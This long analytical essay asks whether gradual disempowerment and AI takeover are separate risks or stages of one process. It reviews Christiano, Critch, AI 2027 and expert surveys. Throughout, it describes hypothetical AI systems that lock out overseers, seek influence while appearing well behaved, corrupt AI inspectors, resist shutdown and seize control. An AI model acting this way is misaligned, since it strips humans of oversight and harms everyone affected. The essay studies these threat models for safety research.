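# Structural Risk and AI Takeover: Separate Risks or Stages of One Process

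## Structural risk, takeover and three ways of relating them

Structural risk and AI takeover are two ways in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause people to lose control over their own societies. In a takeover, one or more AI systems seize control against human wishes, by force, deception or both. Structural risk arises from incentives, competition and institutions, when companies and governments make choices that seem sensible to each of them but together cause harm that nobody planned. The debate centres on one form of structural risk, gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly and possibly permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment and takeover are separate dangers, stages of one process, or the same danger described in two ways.

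Over fifteen years, the ministries of a hypothetical country hand tax assessment, benefits, building permits and procurement to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and neighbouring countries already use them. The civil servants who knew the old procedures retire, and nobody replaces them. In the sixteenth year, parliament votes to return procurement to human officials. The systems lock the ministers out, keep paying for the data centres they run on, and carry on as before. Has the country suffered one failure or two?

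Small changes to the story suggest different answers. If the systems never lock anyone out, but parliament finds that no minister understands them well enough to give an order that works, people have lost control although no system has seized it. This suggests that the slow loss is a danger by itself. If the systems do lock people out, but the country still has a few thousand officials who remember the old procedures, those officials can cut the power and pay pensions by hand for a fortnight, and the affair ends as a scandal. In the original story, then, the slow loss seems to have mattered because it left the country unable to resist. A sceptic might add that systems which did what the country wanted would have warned parliament years earlier, so the fault lay in the systems all along.

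### Misalignment, power-seeking and takeover

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it more narrowly, counting a harm as misalignment only if the system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. It counts a model as acting knowingly even when it follows a learned bias as if by instinct. If an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, the paper classes that as a mistake. The definition also leaves out harms that the developer intended. In the invented country, a procurement system could do exactly what the company that built it intended and still not do what parliament wanted.

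Power-seeking means that an AI system acts to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its task allows. It requires no malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that extra resources and continued operation can help a system reach an objective even if it values neither for its own sake, though whether a given system acts on this depends on its design and constraints. A system can also be misaligned without seeking power. For example, if a ministry rewards a permit system for speed, the system may approve unsafe buildings.

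The usual argument for takeover joins these two ideas. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, sets it out in its profile *Loss of control* as a chain of steps: people build AI systems with long-term goals, such systems may be inclined to seek power, they could succeed in disempowering humanity, and people might create them anyway without enough safeguards. Each step can fail separately. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and stress that it holds only under certain assumptions.

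Definitions of takeover vary, and the differences matter more than they may seem to. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales takes it to mean that AI systems seize power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Bales treats the AI systems' gain and the humans' loss as separate, and asks what must be true for one to produce the other. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, use a wider definition that doesn't require a seizure. For them, a takeover has happened once AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. If the country's systems have drifted towards such goals, the version of the story without a lockout is a takeover for Clarke and Martin but not for Bales. Because the wider definition would settle much of the dispute by definition, "takeover" here will mean an actual seizure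 of power unless an author uses it otherwise.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" entered discussions of AI through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short essay on the website Lawfare. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant a person used AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption. Accidents meant an AI system behaved in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, access restrictions and punishment, although the chain is often much longer.

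The essay's historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this pressure helped turn a crisis among largely defensive governments into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. As the essay acknowledges, historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

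AI can affect its surroundings and be affected by them. AI that tracks missiles and submarines more closely could lead a nuclear state to doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give even a defensive state a reason to escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI at all. In the other direction, competition shapes how people build and use AI. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

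Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish a "structural" perspective by the counterfactual it uses. Someone who thinks about misuse or accidents asks which person or engineer should have acted differently. Someone who takes a structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compared this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of what set the snow moving. The Uber case supports this view less clearly than they suggest. A single engineer who left the brake enabled might have saved a life, so the structural reading also depends on the claim that another engineer under the same pressure would probably have disabled it.

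Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay does not discuss AI systems seizing power. It divides risks by their causes, whereas a takeover is an event that can have structural causes as easily as technical ones. If a company releases an untested, power-seeking system because a rival is about to release one, and the system seizes power, competition between the two companies is a structural cause of the takeover.

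### A box or a lens

Later authors disagreed about what kind of thing the term refers to. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argued in a post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, 2022), that structure is primarily a lens for examining any risk. If so, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, because incentives play some part in every risk. It would make sense to ask instead how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it.

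The same post nevertheless described two groups of risks that the lens highlights. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is dangers like nuclear war, which AI makes more likely even though their immediate cause need not involve AI. Clarke allowed that both groups could overlap with accidents and misuse. The most relevant examples are stories in which people hand control to ever more advanced systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive, until the systems control the future. Clarke attributed these to structural causes and held that they require neither malice nor incompetence. The structural literature thus described a slow loss of control to AI several years before anyone proposed gradual disempowerment as a separate risk.

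Clarke later lost confidence in the sorting, writing in a reply under the post that the categories mostly introduce confusing abstraction. Clarke thought the simpler point worth keeping was that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. One could label a case by its main cause, but nobody has a clear way to decide which cause that is. Another comment in the thread described the finer scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident.

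In a sharper attack, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural in the way that climate change is. On this view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the catastrophe, while the likely culprits are somewhat selfish people willing to trade some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Krueger noted that even the takeover stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the subject, are full of races and teams that rationalise cutting corners. Krueger also warned against using "structural" to mean "not caused by out-of-control AI".

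Several readers objected. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" sounds more like nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wanted to keep some word to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. But Byrnes agreed that some cases are neither accident nor misuse, and gave an example in which two countries each tell an AI to win a war and the two systems together kill everyone.

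Much of this quarrel concerns blame, but Krueger's warning still matters because it rules out sorting catastrophes into "structural" ones and takeovers. Authors still use "structural" as a category. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that AI agents call on, lists structural harms beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes and describes them as mostly theoretical so far. That description can apply to a category of events but hardly to a lens for analysing them. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to combine both readings. Kilian adds a third group, harmful feedback loops, to Clarke's two, and presents structural risks as distinct from direct threats such as misaligned objectives, but also as the foundation of those threats' character and severity.

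Asking whether "structural risk" is separate from takeover therefore compares a kind of cause with a kind of event. Gradual disempowerment is a better concept to compare with takeover because it refers to a process with an outcome that either happens or does not.

### The separate, staged and reductive accounts

On the separate account, gradual disempowerment and takeover are distinct risks with different causes and remedies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) contrast gradual disempowerment with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* states that humanity could lose its influence even if developers prevent AI systems from seeking power or scheming. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

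The staged account treats erosion, meaning any gradual weakening of human influence or of society's ability to respond to threats, as an earlier phase that makes a final seizure or collapse more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in these terms, as small disruptions that accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Authors shift quite easily between this account and the separate one, however. The same paper's summary of the pathway runs from capable AI through the displacement of human labour to a loss of human autonomy, with no critical event, and so looks more like the separate account.

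The reductive account treats structural risk as a way of looking at misalignment and power concentration (control passing to a small group of humans), rather than as an additional risk. Tom Davidson takes this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he praises the idea as a way to see how competition contributes to both threats. He grants that humans could lose power without any AI explicitly seeking it, but he thinks this would still depend on misaligned AI, and he finds it much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

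### Tests for whether two risks are distinct

Participants in this debate rarely state what would make two risks separate. Their arguments draw on at least five tests, which can yield different results for the same case.

Whether structural risk and takeover have different causes depends on how far back one looks. Competition between developers can lead both to slow delegation to AI systems and to the hurried release of a power-seeking system, so the two risks can share a distant cause. The causes differ only closer to the harm, which comes from a system's objectives in a takeover and from thousands of ordinary decisions to delegate in structural risk.

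One way to tell these risks apart is by who takes control. AI systems take it in a takeover, and a small group of people takes it in power concentration. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any single agent being at fault. The invented country goes through gradual disempowerment and then takeover, since nobody took control for the first fifteen years and then particular AI systems did.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three end states: human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people may stay alive and even prosper, but they can no longer steer civilisation or recover the ability to do so. A takeover could lead to any of the three. Slow erosion leads most directly to permanent disempowerment, though 80,000 Hours accepts that extinction could follow in the extreme case. Two risks can therefore share an end state and still need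 separate treatment.

The most practical way to separate these risks is by their remedies, and Shah and colleagues group risks this way. They call a harm structural if it arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. This definition is close to the 2019 counterfactual, which is unsurprising because Dafoe co-wrote the paper. The test does not separate risks cleanly, because remedies overlap. For example, the paper points out that better techniques for aligning models would also give regulators something to require of developers.

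The last test asks whether the probability of one risk depends on the other. Write E for serious erosion and T for takeover. The staged account implies that

P(T | E) > P(T | not E),

that is, takeover is more likely in a society that has eroded than in one that has not. The inequality is necessary for the staged account but does not establish it. A race between developers could raise the chance of E and of T together without either contributing to the other, in which case restoring human administration would do nothing to prevent a takeover. The staged account needs the stronger claim that reducing erosion, with everything else held fixed, would lower the chance of takeover.

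Even if erosion and takeover are dependent, erosion may also be a risk in its own right. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) distinguishes a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, from a cross-cutting risk factor, which is a condition that contributes to several risks. Erosion could be both if it can end in permanent disempowerment without a takeover and can also make a takeover easier. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that pathways to catastrophe in general may interact, but that this is no reason to combine them into one equation.

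Authors on different sides often agree on one of these tests and disagree on another. Kulveit and colleagues and Davidson both accept that people could lose power even if no AI set out to take it, so they agree about the actor. They disagree about the cause, since Davidson traces the loss back to misaligned systems. A defender of the staged account can accept all of the separate account's claims about causes and remedies and argue only that the probabilities are linked. 80,000 Hours gives gradual disempowerment its own profile, but finds its likelihood hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

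## Christiano's two-part story: slow loss, then sudden breakdown

The slow loss and the lockout in the invented country both have counterparts in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a March 2019 blog post by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. The post describes an AI catastrophe in two parts. In Part I, people gradually lose control over society's direction, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper". In Part II, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and the state until a sudden breakdown leaves people unable to recover, which he called "going out with a bang". He argued that a catastrophe would probably not follow the stereotype in which one powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

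Christiano described both parts as the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their creators want. This failure is misalignment in a broad sense. Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires a system to act knowingly, fits Part II easily but fits Part I only where a system knows that its target differs from what the developer wanted. In the comments under the post, Christiano said his median outcome was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

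### Part I: optimising what people can measure

Christiano begins by contrasting persuading a voter named Bob to support Alice with helping him decide whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society he wants. A persuader can try many messages, see which ones work and keep improving without understanding why. Someone helping Bob decide cannot work this way, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error against a score, so it makes persuasion much easier and helping Bob decide only a little easier. For the same reason, it helps more with reducing reported crimes than with reducing crime, and more with increasing wealth on paper than with increasing control over resources.

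The damage comes when institutions use this power. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may start by preventing crime, but eventually it hides its failures and pressures people who complain. Companies that pursue profit eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors own more and more, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something.

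People notice some of this, and for a while they can respond by choosing better measures or banning particular abuses. As the economy grows more complicated, this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the work to AI systems, which again learn by trial and error to pursue something measurable. By the end, any large attempt at reform meets opposition from millions of systems whose simple goals it would frustrate.

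Competition contributes to the slow loss, because a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. AI systems also optimise for looking prosperous, among other things, and people do get richer for a while. Well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, since the purposes the systems serve may seem no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. The outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment, but in Christiano's account it comes from systems that are not trying to do what people want.

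Rohin Shah, commenting under *What failure looks like*, expected people to solve this part by default. He thought the story seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now, when capable AI could also help people reason better. The objection is serious, but training AI to improve people's reasoning may run into the same measurement problem. Christiano lists "persuading me" among the things that are easy to measure and "helping me figure out what's true" among those that are not. A company can easily train an adviser that users rate as helpful, but it is much harder to check that the adviser has improved their judgement.

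### Part II: influence-seeking and correlated failure

Part II describes a different problem, which is that training may produce systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because developers deploy the systems that do, so its score looks the same as that of a policy that shares the developers' goals. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. They might be common, because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default,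 and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

Once established, such systems would be difficult to remove. If developers reward systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors can detect influence-seeking only while they are more sophisticated than the systems they inspect. When AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the inspectors must also be AI systems, and training can make those inspectors seek influence too.

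At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People understand the danger in general terms, but they cannot tell how large it is, and prevention is expensive. Christiano noted that if people catch the small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act.

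The breakdown in Christiano's story is a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time and each failure makes others more likely. It would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems react badly to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face situations unlike any in their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. This resembles the collapse of any complicated, brittle system, except that influence-seekers also have a motive to stop cooperating once society can no longer recover from such a failure, because they then gain more from controlling what comes afterwards than from keeping to the rules. Christiano thinks the main difference from an ordinary disaster is that it leaves behind powerful systems that people probably cannot get rid of.

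Christiano also allowed for a version without visible destruction. In this version, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way. Either version ends in takeover in the strict sense. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that the post's wording had led readers, including a writer at Vox, to think it contained no AI armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that such armies are an important part of Part II.

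The breakdown is the weakest step in the story. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out under the post that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. Every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that influence-seekers might act because they expected people to take their influence back, and that Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful the systems were. Coordinating against opposition seemed difficult to him for systems about as powerful as today's companies, and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Another commenter noted that the scenario doesn't specify whether AI systems must control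 the military, or only basic infrastructure, before a failure becomes irrecoverable. A planner who wanted to prevent the failure would need to know this.

### Two mechanisms, usually in order

Christiano wrote that entrenched influence-seekers could cause a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one in which people lose control completely. This is a staged account, and his later comments strengthen it. He called Part I "misleading" about time because its last sentence mentions people spreading through the stars, which suggests the slow loss might last for ages. He expected an AI takeover to follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. He focused on the slow loss because he saw it as the last period when people could still do something.

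Other passages treat the two parts as aspects of one failure. Christiano saw no clear distinction between a system whose target has become completely unrelated to what people want and a system that is not pursuing the target. If a police system starts seizing property, an investigator may not be able to tell whether it is pursuing a bad measure of public order or protecting itself.

Still, the mechanisms differ, and so do their remedies. Better ways of specifying goals would help with Part I, but influence-seekers could emerge even under a perfectly specified goal. Christiano thought that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, at least for a long while. A later commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the systems in Part I are agents with broad abilities, like those in Part II, rather than simple tools. According to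 a summary of the discussion on the same page, the difference is in behaviour. The systems in Part I are trying to do their jobs very well, while those in Part II take adversarial action to gain control.

Part I makes Part II more dangerous. It leaves institutions dependent on automation, so they cannot switch the systems off and keep operating. It also weakens oversight, because overseers get their information from systems trained to make it look good. Finally, it creates opposition to any reversal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI system that did not want people to undo the change, and that together these systems could prevent it.

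Most of this, however, comes from delegation rather than from bad measures. Suppose a country gave control of its courts, power grid and army to AI systems whose targets matched exactly what citizens wanted, but training had produced hidden influence-seekers among them. The country would be just as dependent on AI as in Part I, though its overseers might be better informed. Part II therefore depends more on widespread delegation, which usually accompanies Part I, than on Part I's distorted goals. On the staged account, then, better measures of crime or welfare would do less to prevent a breakdown than keeping people able to run things without AI.

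In Christiano's account, the slow loss aggravates the risk of Part II, but Part II could also happen without it. He expected that if AI progress were fast enough, events would look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory before systems had spread through society. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that some risk would remain even if almost every aggravating factor he listed were removed.

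It is less clear whether Part I could happen alone. Shulman thought a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and reverse the manipulation, but if they had lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Yet one of Christiano's later failure stories, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes a world where the inner alignment problem (the danger that training produces systems with goals of their own) turns out to be surprisingly small. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile for the size of that problem. So he could imagine failure without much of Part II's mechanism, but thought it fairly unlikely.

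The post barely addresses slow loss under aligned AI. In the comments, Wei Dai listed several further dangers, including AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, and countries that let a single AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage, until it turns on humanity. Christiano replied that the economic race would make his own scenarios worse, but he considered the propaganda a separate problem that was not about intent alignment as such. Wei Dai found this odd, since the propaganda looked like an extreme case of Part I. The boundary between intent alignment and other problems matters because the separate-risks account is about societies whose AI systems do as they are told. Christiano later defended a similar boundary in reply to Andrew Critch, and Davidson compares gradual disempowerment with Part I. But the 2019 story alone cannot show that aligned AI would prevent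 slow loss, because it assumes that alignment has failed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, puts dates on a similar sequence. An invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its research during 2027 until its staff can barely follow the work. They find signs that their latest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In one of the two endings, a committee keeps using it anyway because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which advises the government and oversees a rapidly growing robot economy, and in 2030 AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. As in Christiano's story, people delegate widely before AI systems seize control, but here Agent-4 is already scheming when most of the delegation takes place, and its successor encourages people to delegate more. The scenario would therefore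 be poor evidence that erosion makes takeover possible, since the system that wants to take over causes much of the erosion. In the other ending, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

### The 2021 survey

Few people have tried to measure how likely researchers think each part is. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 researchers (56%) responded. Most of the people they approached worked at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, so the sample was largely people who already took the danger seriously.

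Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. One scenario was takeover by a single hostile system, often associated with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two came from Christiano's post, and the other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI had made worse. In the Part II scenario, several AI systems accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. In the Part I scenario, AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose *some* influence. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to exclude from Part I any case in which Part II or the *Superintelligence* scenario also occurred.

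The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18%, and 25% for "other". Slow loss and sudden breakdown thus came out about equally likely overall, but hardly anyone in the sample rated all the scenarios as equally likely. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. They also disagreed with one another. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. Respondents were not very confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%.

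These figures can't show whether the separate or the staged account is right, because the exclusion clause assigns every case in which both parts happen to Part II. Suppose two researchers, Asha and Ben, each give 12% to Part I, 12% to Part II and nothing to the *Superintelligence* scenario. Their answers are identical even though Asha thinks every Part II breakdown grows out of a Part I world and Ben thinks none does. Asha therefore believes that slow loss features in 24% of AI catastrophes, and might expect that stopping it would prevent all of them, while for Ben the figure is 12%.

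In symbols, let C be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, E the slow loss in Part I, and T either of the two scenarios in which AI systems take control. The survey elicited

P(E and not T | C) and P(T | C),

whereas the staged account depends on comparing P(T | E) with P(T | not E). No arithmetic leads from one pair to the other without an estimate of how often E and T happen together. The answers also assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they contain no information about how likely either scenario is in the first place. And because the shares had to add up to 100%, a respondent who became more worried about breakdown had to reduce something else, even if slow loss now seemed more likely too.

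The answers do show that in 2020 many specialists took slow loss seriously as an end state, since the clause had excluded every case in which slow loss merely led to something worse. Even this needs some caution, because Part I required only the loss of "some" influence and Part II the loss of "all" of it, so respondents were comparing outcomes of different severity. In a reply under the survey, Schuett acknowledged limitations about whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive and advised readers to treat the results only as "signposts".

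### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some newer surveys measure experts' attitudes toward AI threats rather than their probability estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines how convincing experts find different threat models. For RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers coded thousands of written reflections by people in the field and found that only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Asking people for their greatest worry is very different from asking them to assume a catastrophe and explain it. Someone who gives a takeover a 10% chance may still worry more about something happening now.

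The closest current figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the panel's anonymous answers and reasons. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. Misaligned AI and loss of human agency were separate items, and about 125 people claimed expertise in each. For every risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a civilisational scale.

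The panel gave misalignment an average probability of about 17% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 9% if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. It put loss of agency between 5% and 10% with the same precautions. It put the competitive race between developers and states at 17% without new precautions and 7% with them, and the concentration of power at 18% and 11%. The race thus appeared to be one of the easier risks to reduce and the concentration of power one of the hardest, although Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting figures also had more room to fall.

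These numbers are a poor substitute for separate estimates of erosion and takeover. The definition of lost agency includes people who feel disempowered or can no longer shape a fulfilling life, and one expert justified a rating with suicides linked to emotional reliance on chatbots. These harms to individuals are very different from a society losing the ability to steer itself. The definition of misalignment includes power-seeking but does not require a seizure of power. A five-year horizon also suits a sudden event better than a process that might take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic levels of security harm than of gradual social change, which could have skewed the ratings.

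The categories also overlap. The study defines the race as competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe involving a misaligned system released in a hurry could count under both the race and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Readers therefore cannot add the figures for misalignment and lost agency, or tell from them whether one makes the other more likely.

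The written comments address that question more directly than the ratings do. One expert named loss of agency as a top concern and suspected it would come from millions of autonomous AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen or intended. By then, people would depend on the agents too heavily to "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. The same expert listed misalignment as a separate concern, for the reasons Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made familiar.

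## The production web: is an economy that leaves humans behind a failure of alignment?

In March 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described the "production web", an economy of automated companies that gradually stops needing people and finally makes the planet uninhabitable for them. Nobody in the story intends this, and no single company or AI system causes it. Christiano, who had told his own story of slow loss and sudden breakdown two years earlier, replied that AI systems that did what their owners wanted would have prevented the disaster. Davidson's reductive account revived much the same dispute in 2025.

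### From management software to a closed economy

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) begins its scenario with software that analyses a company's cash flows, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives.

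The most automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest, and they begin to form an economy of their own. The first members are companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without buying anything from outside the group. One of them develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

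Critch's companies can buy from one another, so they can do without human customers. This removes a constraint that most people would expect to keep the economy tied to human wants. A later post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), lists the industries needed to build and maintain machines, including mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. Farming, healthcare, education and entertainment serve only people, so a machine economy could keep growing while they declined.

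For a long time people have little reason to complain, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because courts applying competition law consider mainly whether consumers benefit, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

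### An outcome that doesn't depend on who does what

Critch retold the story with different actors, and all the versions end with human extinction. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster version takes about two years and involves automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency.

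He called what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for the result better than the identity of any particular firm does.

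Critch thought that a robust process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so the economy keeps automating. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore change little. Similarly, when a group is walking to a restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

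The idea also covers war. Two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system detects one. If one system malfunctions, war starts whether the system retaliates automatically or a human officer follows standing orders to retaliate. Better detectors would help, but so would a relationship that didn't rest on mutual threats. Critch noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk was similar, but thought they had said little about the control loops that keep such processes going.

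The variations explain the concept well, but they are weak evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all of them and kept the competitive pressure in each. One reader who admired the post objected to its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against automation. If either happens often enough, the loop is weaker than the story requires.

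In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy that sorts societal-scale risks from AI by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are acting as one, and whether they mean to cause it. The production web belongs in the category where responsibility is spread so widely that nobody in particular is to blame. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) also separate misalignment from systemic risks, which they say can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. They warn that the categories overlap, and the production web is an example. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were "large and opaque networks of parameters" tuned during the early software boom, which sounds very much like misalignment.

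### Would an aligned chief executive have warned the board?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented under the post that the management software wasn't aligned with its owners, so the story gave no reason to look for a new kind of problem. Christiano agreed. He thought an aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board as its company stopped benefiting anyone. He expected other companies' AI systems, if they were aligned too, to want to avoid the outcome and to welcome human help. And if machines could still secure electricity and new factories for themselves, he argued, aligned machines would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for people.

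Critch answered with a more detailed story, in which the AI chief executive at first checks its decisions with the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without consulting them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange a deal. Critch mentioned competition law as one obstacle. He considers the AI highly aligned with its board and attributes the failure to bargaining between boards.

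Christiano considered this a textbook case of misalignment. He argued that a system is misaligned if it keeps its owner content from day to day while moving ever further from what the owner wants, or if it takes someone's property and won't return it on request. He also saw the need for constant check-ins to prevent such behaviour as a sign of misalignment.

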